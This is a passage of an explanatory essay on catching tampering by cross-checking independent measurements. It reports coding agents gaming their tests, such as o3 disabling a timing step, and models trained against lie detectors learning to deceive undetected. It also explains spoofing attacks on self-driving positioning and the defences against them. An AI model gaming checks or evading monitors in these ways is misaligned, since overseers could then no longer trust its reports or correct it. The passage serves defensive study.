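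Some of the successes are doubtful too. Mistral did not properly learn the shortcut for modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), yet the detectors averaged 0.88 on that task. If the model mostly reasoned the same way, the detectors can hardly have been detecting a different way of reasoning, and may have been responding to the names instead.

Names had inflated earlier results. In 2023, when every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every abnormal one contained "Bob", a simple detector averaged 0.95. EleutherAI, which ran both sets of experiments, found that the same approach did significantly worse once the names varied. The best new detector for Mistral averaged 0.87. Another reached 0.94, but it needed a large batch of unlabelled test examples, so it could not catch the first abnormal answer as it happened.

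Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors might be useful where a missed case does little harm, but that high-stakes uses would need better detectors and tests. Their results don't refute ARC's proposal, because none of the detectors constructs an explanation of the model's behaviour. They do show that statistically unusual activity inside the model is an unreliable sign that its behaviour is happening for a different reason than usual. The experiments also didn't involve several measurements of one outcome, so they don't show how much disagreement between measurements could help.

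### Can anyone measure the outcome several times?

Critics have objected that the approach needs several measurements that are reliable unless someone tampers with them, and that people may not be able to construct these for most of the important tasks they would give to a very capable AI. For example, nobody has even one trustworthy measure of whether an economic policy is wise or a research programme is on the right track.

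Roger and colleagues acknowledge that their approach covers only concrete outcomes that people can recognise and that appear soon after the action, perhaps within a week. They also accept that measuring some of these outcomes several times may be hard or expensive. Their example of the approach's limits is an AI that does AI safety research. If people can recognise good research only when it is finished, even perfect detection of tampering would not reveal that the AI was quietly doing poor work.

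But they argue that such outcomes are enough for many jobs. The worst failures of an AI that runs a power plant would be concrete, such as buying electricity and reselling it as its own, or hacking the meters. An operator can check fuel deliveries, the temperature of the cooling water and the current in the cables. Almost any observation that would differ if the claimed result were false can also serve as a measurement, even if it doesn't come from a dedicated sensor.

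This reply seems right for power plants and parcels, but it narrows the claim. The method would protect the evidence for outcomes that people already know how to recognise, without helping them decide what counts as a good outcome.

### What coding agents do with tests

Extra measurements are easy to add in programming. A coding agent, an AI that writes and runs software, often has a written specification and some tests it can see. Its developers can keep other tests hidden. If the agent's program passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, the agent may have written code that recognises the visible tests and returns the expected answers.

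AI agents do interfere with their tests. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. In the research tasks, the model could see how the scoring worked. One of them asked o3 to make a program faster. Instead, it searched the computer's memory for the answer that the scoring software had already calculated, then disabled a step the software needed to time the program properly.

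A mismatch between two sets of tests is usually weak evidence of cheating. Suppose that 5% of the programs that pass the visible tests were written to cheat them, that 95% of the cheating programs fail a hidden test, and that 10% of the honest programs fail one because of an ordinary bug. Cheating would then account for only a third of the mismatches.

Figures from software benchmarks suggest that innocent mismatches are common. You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu (2025) studied programs that AI systems had written for SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. Of the programs that the benchmark had accepted as correct, 7.8% failed the developers' full set of tests. Nearly 30% of the accepted programs behaved differently from the developers' own solution, but the researchers could confirm that only about 29% of those were wrong. In early 2026, OpenAI examined 138 problems that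 its models often failed in a curated version of SWE-bench, and found that at least 59% had flawed tests that would reject correct programs.

Hidden tests may add little to what reading the code reveals. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that makes cheating easy, compared hidden tests with a language model that judged each program. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding the hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

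In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini altered tests to contradict the specification, for example by changing one expected answer. No program can satisfy both, so an agent that passes must have violated the specification, for example by special-casing or editing the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible SWE-bench problems with one altered answer. On a version with directly contradictory tests, it passed 54%, which fell to 9% when the researchers gave it an explicit option to stop and report the problem.

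These rates measure how often the agent fails to act on a contradiction between two of its own channels, much as the models in the film study answered questions with false premises. They do not measure how often it would cheat on ordinary problems, which have an honest solution. They also describe models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

Language models also checked the records of the agents' work for cheating. They caught 86% to 89% of it on short, self-contained problems, but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench problems, where an agent could change several files and give a plausible reason for each change.

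## How can an adversary exploit a system that acts on disagreement?

A system that compares its channels has to do something when they disagree, such as discard a reading, stop the vehicle or withhold a reward. An attacker usually wants the channels to agree so that nobody notices the tampering, but one who can cause a disagreement may be able to choose which of these responses happens, and when.

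### Making an honest sensor look wrong

Self-driving cars need to know their position to within centimetres. Most combine satellite positioning with inertial sensors and a lidar locator, which matches laser scans to a detailed map. The usual program for this is a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the position and of that estimate's variance, P. When a reading with variance R arrives, the filter moves the estimate part of the way towards it. In one dimension:

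fraction of the way = P / (P + R)

This is reliability weighting again, with the filter's own estimate as one of the cues. As a protection against wild readings, the filter first applies an outlier test. It typically discards a reading if

(reading − estimate)² / (P + R) > 3.84

Since 3.84 is 1.96 squared, the filter discards readings more than about two standard deviations from the estimate.

An adversary can exploit this filter because its estimate already includes the earlier readings, along with any false ones. Suppose the cut-off works out at 1 metre, and false satellite readings have dragged the estimate 1.2 metres to the left. The correct lidar position is now 1.2 metres from the estimate, so the filter discards it. A false satellite position another half metre to the left is within the cut-off, so the filter accepts it and the estimate moves further left.

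Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found this "take-over effect" in the positioning filter of Baidu's Apollo driving software and built an attack called FusionRipper to exploit it. The attack needs only one wrong sensor because the corrupted estimate agrees with it, whereas on the aircraft at Perpignan two wrong sensors outvoted a correct one.

Combining sensors usually resisted spoofing in a test on a recorded drive. Researchers searched for the most damaging false satellite positions in each ten-second stretch. In 76% of the stretches, even these could not shift the estimate of the car's position by 0.9 metres, the error needed to take a car off a local road. The first false reading had little effect, and the lidar locator supplied five corrections before the next false reading arrived. But in 14% of the stretches, the error exceeded 2 metres. It grew exponentially,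 and by the end the filter that combines the sensors was discarding the lidar positions. This tended to happen when the filter's estimate was uncertain and the lidar locator reported high uncertainty, so the filter gave the satellite receiver more weight, as its designers intended.

An attacker cannot predict these periods, so FusionRipper first probes for one and then exploits it. Its success rate depends on the test:

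| Test | Car leaves the road | Car enters the opposite lane |
|---|---|---|
| FusionRipper, best settings for each of six recordings | at least 97% | at least 91% |
| FusionRipper, settings chosen beforehand | 84% | 81% |
| FusionRipper, later test with larger errors | 60% | 46% |
| A newer attack in that later test | 82% | 74% |

The top row assumes the attacker can keep up the attack for two minutes and happens to use settings that suit the drive. The last two rows come from *The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which added errors in the attacker's aim and timing. The paper's own attack does better by targeting cars that are accelerating or cruising fast. The researchers inserted the false readings into the data instead of broadcasting signals, but they also did this on a real, slow-moving vehicle, which hit the kerb.

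Before publishing, FusionRipper's designers warned 29 companies. According to Synced (2021), 17 had started investigating and one was working on a fix. As a stopgap, the designers suggested using a camera to check the car's position in its lane and making an emergency stop if the check failed.

### A check against the lane markings

*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) turned that suggestion into a defence called LD3. LD3 calculates the car's distance from the centre of its lane in two ways, once from the filter's position on a map and once from the camera's view of the painted lines. If false readings shift the estimated position to the right, the car steers left to compensate, and the camera shows it moving left.

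LD3 detected all 562 simulated attacks on four recorded drives and raised no false alarms. Another check, which predicted the car's motion from physics, did only slightly better than guessing because its predictions could be a metre out within a second.

The perfect score is probably optimistic, since the researchers chose the alarm settings that worked best on these same drives. LD3 also had a perfect score on a night drive, but that drive covered only about 25 kilometres. With no false alarms over that distance, the true rate could still be as high as one every 8 kilometres (at 95% confidence), which would make a taxi unusable.

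Detection alone did not protect the car. When a simpler version of LD3 braked hard but kept steering by the filter's position, more than 75% of the attacks on one motorway recording still succeeded. The full version steers by a mixture of the two estimates while it brakes, and gives less weight to whichever one has recently put the car further from the centre of the lane. With this steering, no attack reached its goal, and every car stopped inside its lane. In a car park test at up to 4 metres a second, LD3 also stopped a full-sized vehicle within 10 centimetres of the centre.

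The added channel can also be attacked. Other researchers have misled lane detectors with patterns on the road surface, and an attacker who coordinated such a pattern with false satellite signals could in theory get past LD3. Its designers consider this very hard, because the pattern has to be in place beforehand and FusionRipper's attacker doesn't know where the filter will be vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 attack weakens that argument because it depends on how the car is moving, and it is easier to guess where a car will pull away from a standstill than when its filter will be uncertain. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes a practical attack on lidar-based positioning as well. All three channels therefore have known attacks, and the protection comes from the difficulty of combining them.

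### Drifting below the threshold

A patient attacker can keep every disagreement too small for the system to act on. Zhang and colleagues expect that monitoring a filter's internal state would work poorly against small changes that build up gradually. If the system also recalibrates, the total error can grow without limit.

Suppose the delivery robot's software assumes that any lasting gap between its satellite and camera positions comes from a crooked camera. Each second, it corrects the camera position by a fraction α of the remaining gap. A spoofer moves the satellite position by v metres a second. The gap grows by v each second and shrinks by α times its size, so it levels off where the two are equal:

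remaining gap = v / α

If α is 1% and v is 1 centimetre a second, the gap levels off at 1 metre. After an hour the satellite position is 36 metres wrong, and the camera position has followed it to within a metre. A check with a threshold of 16.5 metres would raise hardly any more alarms than usual.

Correcting the satellite position to match the camera position would defeat an attacker who spoofs the satellite signal, but it would help one who can shift the camera position. Recalibration is safe only if the attacker can't alter the channel that the software treats as correct.

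Cumulative tests are the standard way to catch small, persistent gaps. LD3 uses one called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. After each comparison it updates a total S:

new S = max(0, old S + |gap| − b)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. The allowance b covers ordinary disagreement. In normal driving the gap stayed below 0.6 metres, so the extended version of the LD3 paper sets b at 0.6 and τ at 0.1. A steady gap of 0.55 metres never adds anything to the total. A steady gap of 0.65 metres adds 0.05 each time and sets off the alarm at the third comparison.

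An attacker who wants to stay hidden can therefore cause a gap of 0.7 metres once, which is about enough to touch the lane line, or a gap of 0.6 metres for as long as they like. An attacker who knows exactly when the lane detector will make a large error, and in which direction, could move the car by 1.29 metres at worst, just short of the 1.3 metres needed to leave a local road.

The test therefore limits how much tampering can go undetected, and the limit depends on how closely the channels agree without tampering. The delivery robot's two positions differ by 4 metres on average when nobody has tampered with them, so b would have to be larger than that. With b at 5 metres, a spoofer could hide a steady shift of about 3.6 metres.

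A cumulative test also has to use a reference that the software doesn't adjust. In the example of the crooked camera, the corrected gap is only 1 metre, and adding up such gaps would reveal nothing. Painted lane lines are a good reference partly because the car's software can't move them.

### Setting off alarms on purpose

Making two channels disagree is much easier than making them agree on a falsehood, because the attacker needs access to only one channel and doesn't have to control what the system concludes. If the system stops whenever its channels conflict, the attacker can cause a conflict to stop it, which may be their only goal.

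LD3 has this weakness by design. The camera plays no part in steering until the alarm goes off, so someone who misleads only the lane detector cannot push the car out of its lane, but may be able to make it stop. In the extended paper's simulation of such an attack, the car strayed an average of 8 centimetres from the centre of the lane and stopped 2 centimetres from it. The researchers count this as a success, which it is if the aim is to keep the car in its lane. However, a car braking from motorway speed at LD3's planned rate would be stationary in a traffic lane within about 7 seconds, and its safety would then depend on the drivers behind. The researchers also assumed that the alarm would go off, so the simulation doesn't show how easily a pattern on the road could trigger it.

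An attacker can stop a vehicle even if it has no cross-check. Zhang, Luo and colleagues' survey of sensor attacks includes false radar signals that make a vehicle detect a nonexistent object and brake, change lanes or stall. A cross-check can prevent some of these stops by rejecting an object that only one sensor detects. But if the vehicle stops whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker can also stop it by causing a disagreement.

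Repeated false alarms can also lead the operator to loosen the check or ignore its alarms. In the earlier example of 10 million delivery trips, about 1% of alarms came from tampering. Pranksters who set off another 10,000 alarms would halve the share that pointed to a real theft. The operator might then raise the threshold from 16.5 to 20 metres, which would reduce the share of 10-metre shifts that the check catches from 10% to 2%. The higher threshold wouldn't stop the pranksters, who could create a larger gap. If the operator began to dismiss alarms unread, even large shifts by a thief could go unnoticed.

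The best protection is to respond to alarms in a way that does little harm if the alarm is false. A robot delivering parcels could slow down and consult a third channel before stopping, or finish the trip and hold back the payment until someone had looked at the evidence. A car at speed has less time for such checks, and a mild response gives less protection when the attack is real.

### Dismissing real evidence as fake

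People can cause the same trouble just by making a false claim. A customer who has received a parcel can say that the driver's genuine photograph is AI-generated, which creates a disagreement between two channels even though nobody has tampered with the photograph. The claim is more believable now that some drivers do send fakes. Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage for liars the "liar's dividend" in 2019.

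An allegation that a video of Gabon's president was a deepfake helped provoke a failed military coup, according to *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024). The researchers tested the effect of such allegations in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals involving four politicians, followed by invented responses in which the politician called the story fake. Some responses stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, while others blamed political opponents and asked supporters to rally.

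Both kinds of response raised support for the politician across party lines when the scandal was reported in writing. They worked better than an apology or silence, and at least as well as a plain denial. They mostly failed against video, although blaming opponents worked in one of the two experiments that used video. A fact-check could eliminate the benefit.

These results are stronger evidence that calling a scandal fake helps a politician than that it persuades people. The effects on belief in the scandal were mixed, and general trust in the media did not fall. Some supporters may just have wanted a reason to stay loyal. The experiments also predate video generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, so a recording may no longer counter a false denial as well as it did then.

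A delivery company should give little weight to a customer's unsupported claim that a photograph is forged. If dishonest customers make the claim about real photographs as readily as honest customers make it about fake ones, it barely changes the odds that a given photograph is fake. The company needs evidence beyond the customer's word, such as a photograph of the real door.

### Training a system against the check

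An AI developer may also want to use the check in training by lowering the reward whenever channels disagree. There are good arguments both that this would make the system honest and that it would make it better at lying.

Training may favor honesty because the truth is easy to keep consistent. A robot that delivers the parcel gets a matching photograph and confirmation without further effort, while a robot that cheats has to forge both. If partial forgeries lose reward, training may discourage forgery long before the robot finds a complete one. A system that starts out honest is even less likely to find one.

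A penalty for disagreement between channels applies only when the check detects the disagreement. If a system can fake every channel more easily than it can do the task, a perfect forgery earns the most reward, and the system may find one if it tries enough different things. Uesato and colleagues' agent learned to evade its detector in this way.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, produced both honesty and evasion in language models. Their check was a lie detector, a linear probe that uses a model's hidden state to classify an answer as truthful or deceptive. It doesn't compare separate channels, but it creates the same choice between telling the truth and evading the check. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts information the model has. In one example,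 an executive asks an entertainment app's assistant whether anything has gone wrong, and the deceptive answer hides that the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

The scoring imitated human raters who prefer a pleasant lie unless someone points it out. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth scored 1 and a detected lie scored −1. If the detector catches a share p of lies, the average score for lying is

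2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

A lie's average score is less than 1 whenever p is above one third, so random lies score worse than the truth even against a mediocre detector. But the lies that training produces may not be random. If the detector catches only 10% of lies of a certain kind, those lies score 1.7 on average, and training will favour them over the truth.

How deceptive the models became depended on how accurate the detector was, how much the model explored, and how strongly training penalised it for moving away from the original model. When models learned from their own varied attempts, some ended up deceiving in over 85% of their answers while evading the detector. The same method produced honest models when the detector was sufficiently accurate or the penalty for change was strong enough. Models that learned only from a fixed set of answers, and so explored little, had deception rates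 below 25% with detectors of realistic accuracy.

The detector caught about 35% of lies when the researchers allowed almost no false alarms, and 99.8% when they let it flag a quarter of the truthful answers. In their scheme, an expensive human reviewer has to check every flagged answer, so catching more lies this way means paying for more reviews of truthful answers. The models were small, and their makers had already trained them to be honest, which may have made the honest outcome easier to reach.

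Cundy and Gleave could tell the outcomes apart because they used a language model, separate from the lie detector, to compare each answer with the facts in the question. Its verdicts matched people's 91% of the time. A developer with only the lie detector would have seen its alarms become rare in both cases. It therefore makes sense to keep at least one good check out of training and use it only to measure the result. Even that measurement can mislead, because a model can treat inconsistencies in its inputs as a sign of a staged test and may behave differently in ordinary use.

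## What makes agreement between channels harder to fake?

If a developer keeps a check out of training, the AI system doesn't get the practice it would need to evade that check. Outside attackers also have to learn what a check expects before they can satisfy it. Agreement between channels is therefore better evidence when a tamperer could fake it only by breaking into two separate places or by knowing something that nobody can find out in time.

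### Channels that do not share a weakness

Two cameras of the same model have the same lens, supplier and software, so fog blinds both and one bad update can corrupt both. A camera and a radar work on different physical principles and fail in different weather, but they still share a weakness if one computer handles both signals. A designer can look for such weaknesses by listing what each kind of access would let a tamperer change. For the delivery robot, the list might look like this:

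| What the tamperer controls | Satellite position | Camera position | Doorstep photograph | Customer's confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A radio transmitter near the robot | yes | no | no | no |
| The robot's software | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The customer's phone | no | no | no | yes |
| The server that stores the evidence | no | no | yes | yes |

A second camera on the robot would only repeat the camera column. The customer's confirmation adds more, because an intruder in the robot's software can't reach the customer's phone. Someone who broke into the server could still change both the photograph and the confirmation, so the company might pay another firm to keep a copy of one of them.

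Engineers can measure how strongly the channels' ordinary errors are correlated, but they need a reference for this, because sensors that share an error agree with each other. They could drive the robot past surveyed points and record both position errors each time. If the errors average zero, then

correlation = average of (satellite error × camera error) / (σ₁σ₂)

If the two position errors have standard deviations of 4 and 3 metres and their product averages 6, their correlation is 0.5. The gap between the two positions then has a variance of 4² + 3² − 2 × 6 = 13 and a standard deviation of 3.6 metres, compared with 5 metres if the errors were independent.

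Rare failures need a different method, counting how often they coincide. If two sensors each fail on 1 trip in 1,000, independent failures should coincide on about 10 trips in 10 million. An operator who found 110 such trips could attribute about 100 of them to common causes. Neither method measures the risk of deliberate tampering, since an attacker can corrupt two channels whose ordinary errors are unrelated. To estimate that risk, the operator could hire people to attack the system and record how many channels each break-in reaches.

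### Predicting the effects of one's own movement

A system can also make its channels harder to forge by acting on the world and checking that each channel responds as it should. Animals make a similar comparison. When we move our eyes, the image sweeps across the retina but the room seems to stay still. The usual explanation is that the brain keeps a copy of each command to the eye muscles, predicts how the image will shift and allows for it. This also explains why the room seems to move when we press gently on the side of an eye, since the finger moves the eye without any such command.

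Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt described this comparison in 1950 and called it the reafference principle. Their best-known evidence came from flies. A fly inside a striped drum turns to follow the stripes when the drum rotates. When the fly turns by itself, the stripes also sweep across its eyes, but it does not turn back to follow them. To test whether flies ignore visual motion while they are moving, von Holst and Mittelstaedt twisted a fly's head upside down and fixed it there, which reversed the motion it saw. A fly that ignored the motion would have walked normally, but this one kept circling. Each turn produced the opposite of the expected motion, and the fly's attempt to correct the error made it turn further.

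Animals use the prediction mainly to cancel the effects of their own movements, as the neurons in the monkeys' brainstems appear to do. A security engineer can use it to check for the expected effect. If the robot turns left and the camera's picture doesn't shift, the picture may be a recording. However, an attacker who knew the robot's route could choose a recording with a left turn in the right place, so some of the movement has to be unpredictable.

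### A small secret signal

In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence against replay attacks, in which an attacker records a sensor's normal readings and plays them back to hide what is happening. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* that ordinary checks can miss this because, if a machine is running steadily, yesterday's readings have the same statistics as today's. The defence adds a small random signal to the machine's control inputs and tests whether the readings respond to it.

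Suppose the delivery robot's software adds a secret steering nudge every second. The nudges move the robot sideways by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and bumps in the pavement independently add random sideways movement with the same standard deviation. The software has a record of each nudge, so it subtracts the nudge's expected effect from the measured sideways movement.

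- If the reading is live, only the effect of the bumps is left, with a variance of 1.
- If the reading is a replay, it contains the effect of an old nudge and lacks the effect of the new one. The variance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

Checking a single reading, with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, would detect a replay only 6% of the time. But if the software adds up the squares of 50 of these differences, the total averages 50 for live readings and 150 for replayed ones. An alarm threshold of 87 then keeps the same false alarm rate and detects more than 99% of replays.

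The nudges make the robot less steady, raising the standard deviation of its sideways movement from 1 to 1.4 centimetres. Halving their size would reduce that to 1.1 centimetres, but the test would then need about 350 readings and take nearly six minutes instead of 50 seconds.

In *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes*, Porter, Joshi and colleagues (2018) measured the secret signal's effect on a real wheeled robot that drove repeatedly down a 16-metre hallway. The signal raised the robot's average position error from 2.6 to 5.1 centimetres, but the test detected attacks that three standard detectors missed.

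Cameras are harder to test this way, because no simple formula predicts the picture that should follow a nudge. Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, trained a neural network to predict a compressed description of the next few images from the commands sent to a robot arm. In simulation, the arm had to reach a target without hitting a moving human arm. With the secret signal, the system caught 29 of 30 replays, typically in 1.2 seconds. It caught none without the signal. But adding the signal also raised the number of false alarms from none to 6 in 30 runs with no attack.

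These tests assume that the attacker can't read the secret signal. An intruder in the robot's control software could read each nudge and edit the recording to include the right response. An attacker could also add an error very slowly to the live readings, which would still contain the response to each nudge.

The software must also predict the machine's response accurately. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues, 2017) found that a badly designed test could not distinguish an attack on a vehicle's sensors from wind. Liu, Mo and colleagues' method learns the machine's behaviour while the machine runs, which helps when parts wear out, but it assumes that no attack happens while it is learning.

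### Going silent at random

Some sensors, such as lidar and radar, send out energy and measure what comes back. They can test their surroundings by briefly switching off their transmitters, because anything they still receive must come from another source.

PyCRA, introduced in 2015, switches off a sensor's own signal at random moments to check for an attacker's signal. In *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016) tested it on a magnetic sensor of the kind that measures wheel speed for anti-lock brakes. Even an attacker who notices the silence and stops transmitting needs a moment to do so, because no physical signal drops to zero instantly. The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade, so PyCRA predicts what remains of it and subtracts that from the reading.

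PyCRA caught attackers who were too slow to stop transmitting when the sensor went silent. At 10,000 readings a second, it reliably caught those who needed at least 0.5 to 0.7 milliseconds to stop. At 30,000, it could catch those who needed only 0.1 to 0.2. Shoukry and colleagues argued that practical attack equipment would be much slower than that. They also proposed restarting the sensor's signal at reduced strength after each silence, so that the attacker takes longer to notice it (four times as long at half strength).

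Shin, Son and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Race*, nevertheless bypassed PyCRA completely. They built its check into a medical drop counter, which monitors the flow of an intravenous drip, and got past it with a cheap microcontroller and a few crude components. They concluded that no robust, general defence against spoofing such sensors existed at the time.

PyCRA also stops the sensor from taking normal measurements during each silence, though losing a few milliseconds rarely matters. Its predictions of how the sensor's signal fades become less accurate as the sensor ages or changes temperature.

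Unpredictability can also help beyond physical sensors. If tests are hidden, a coding agent cannot write code just to pass them, and decoupled approval chooses at random which action the supervisor scores. A delivery company could ask its drivers for a short video of the doorstep from an angle chosen at the time of delivery. A driver could not use a picture prepared in advance, but the check would work only as long as filming the real door is quicker than generating a convincing fake.

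### Signed positions and signed pictures

A digital signature shows that a message came from someone who holds a particular secret key and that nobody has changed it since. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has offered authenticated navigation messages since 24 July 2025. A satellite broadcasts a short code calculated from the message and a secret key, and the system reveals the key later. By then it is too late to forge the code, if the receiver's clock is roughly right. The code is 40 bits long, according to EUSPA, the EU's space agency, so a random guess would succeed about once in a trillion attempts.

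The service is already in commercial use. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph (a device that records driving times) that supports the service, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Many existing receivers need only a software update to support it (ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing*).

The code authenticates the contents of the message, such as the satellite's orbit, but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance from the satellite. Someone could pick up genuine signals in one street and rebroadcast them in another. Every code would be correct, but a receiver in the second street would calculate that it was in the first.

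Galileo's operators are preparing a second service that will authenticate the ranging signal itself. They began encrypting that signal on some satellites for internal tests in December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, but the service had not launched by July 2026. It should make ranging signals much harder to counterfeit, but an attacker could still rebroadcast a genuine one. If the signal were relayed from a neighbouring street, a receiver would need a clock accurate to less than a millionth of a second to detect the delay.

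The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a similar standard for pictures, video, sound and documents. A camera or program attaches a signed record of how it made or edited the file, including any use of AI. Software that checks the file reports the record as "valid" if nobody has altered it or the content, and as "trusted" if the signer is also on C2PA's approved list. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance tests (C2PA, *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance*, 2026). Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to meet the stricter of C2PA's two security levels, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

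Most genuine pictures don't have a C2PA record, and taking a screenshot removes it. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of a fake, though C2PA advises caution when there isn't one. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, from a standards body for the news industry, found records in 15 of 6,845 images sampled in 2026, or 0.22%. If that is the share among genuine pictures, and no fakes have records, a missing record multiplies the odds of a fake by 1 / 0.9978, or 1.002. A missing record would be much stronger evidence for a delivery company whose own app signed every photograph.

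A trusted record does not show that the scene was real. A driver could point a phone that signs its photos at a screen showing an AI-generated doorstep, or photograph the parcel at the right door and then take it away. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that the C2PA standard is not meant to determine directly whether content is trustworthy.

### Choosing a response

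When an alarm goes off, the system can give the suspect channel less weight, stop, collect another observation or ask a person. The best choice depends on how much harm a false alarm would do.

Suppose that 10% of the delivery robot's alarms are genuine and that ignoring a genuine one costs $100. Stopping prevents this loss, but a needless stop costs F dollars. A second observation costs 50 cents, detects 90% of tampering and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, independently of the first check. Asking a person costs $5 and, to keep the example simple, always gives the right answer. The expected costs are then

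- carrying on: 0.1 × 100 = $10
- stopping: 0.9 × F
- a second observation, then stopping only if it also raises an alarm: 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.05 × F = 1.50 + 0.045F
- asking a person: $5

| Where the robot is | Cost of a needless stop | Carry on | Stop | Observe again | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a quiet courtyard | $1 | $10 | **$0.90** | $1.55 | $5 |
| On its way to a waiting customer | $20 | $10 | $18 | **$2.40** | $5 |
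| On a busy crossing | $100 | $10 | $90 | $6 | **$5** |

The cheapest response also depends on the share of alarms that are genuine. If only 1% were, carrying on would cost $1 on average and would be the cheapest response in the last two rows.

Giving a channel less weight works for quantities that software can blend, such as two position estimates. It makes less sense for yes-or-no reports, such as whether a parcel was delivered, because there is no value between yes and no. *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (2019) simulates a car that switches to another sensor altogether when its secret-signal test detects an attack. Switching is safe only if the attacker can't also tamper with the new sensor.

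The time available to react also varies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* that a detector should adjust its balance between speed and false alarms as the machine's situation changes. The delivery robot could average its readings for a minute before reacting in the middle of a wide pavement, but beside the kerb it might have to react within a second and accept more false alarms.

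Parameshwaran and colleagues made their robot arm stop automatically. In 30 simulated attacks without this response, the robot arm came within 3 centimetres of the human arm 20 times. It never came that close when the automatic stop was used. Stopping is a good response for a robot arm because a false alarm usually just interrupts the task, although at the simulated rate there would be a false alarm in about one run in five. The stop relied on measurements of the robot arm's position and speed, which the researchers assumed the attacker could not change.

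Asking a person helps only if they have evidence that the tamperer doesn't control. In those attacks, the replayed images showed the robot moving away from the human arm while the real robot was moving closer, so a supervisor watching the same images would probably have told the robot to continue.
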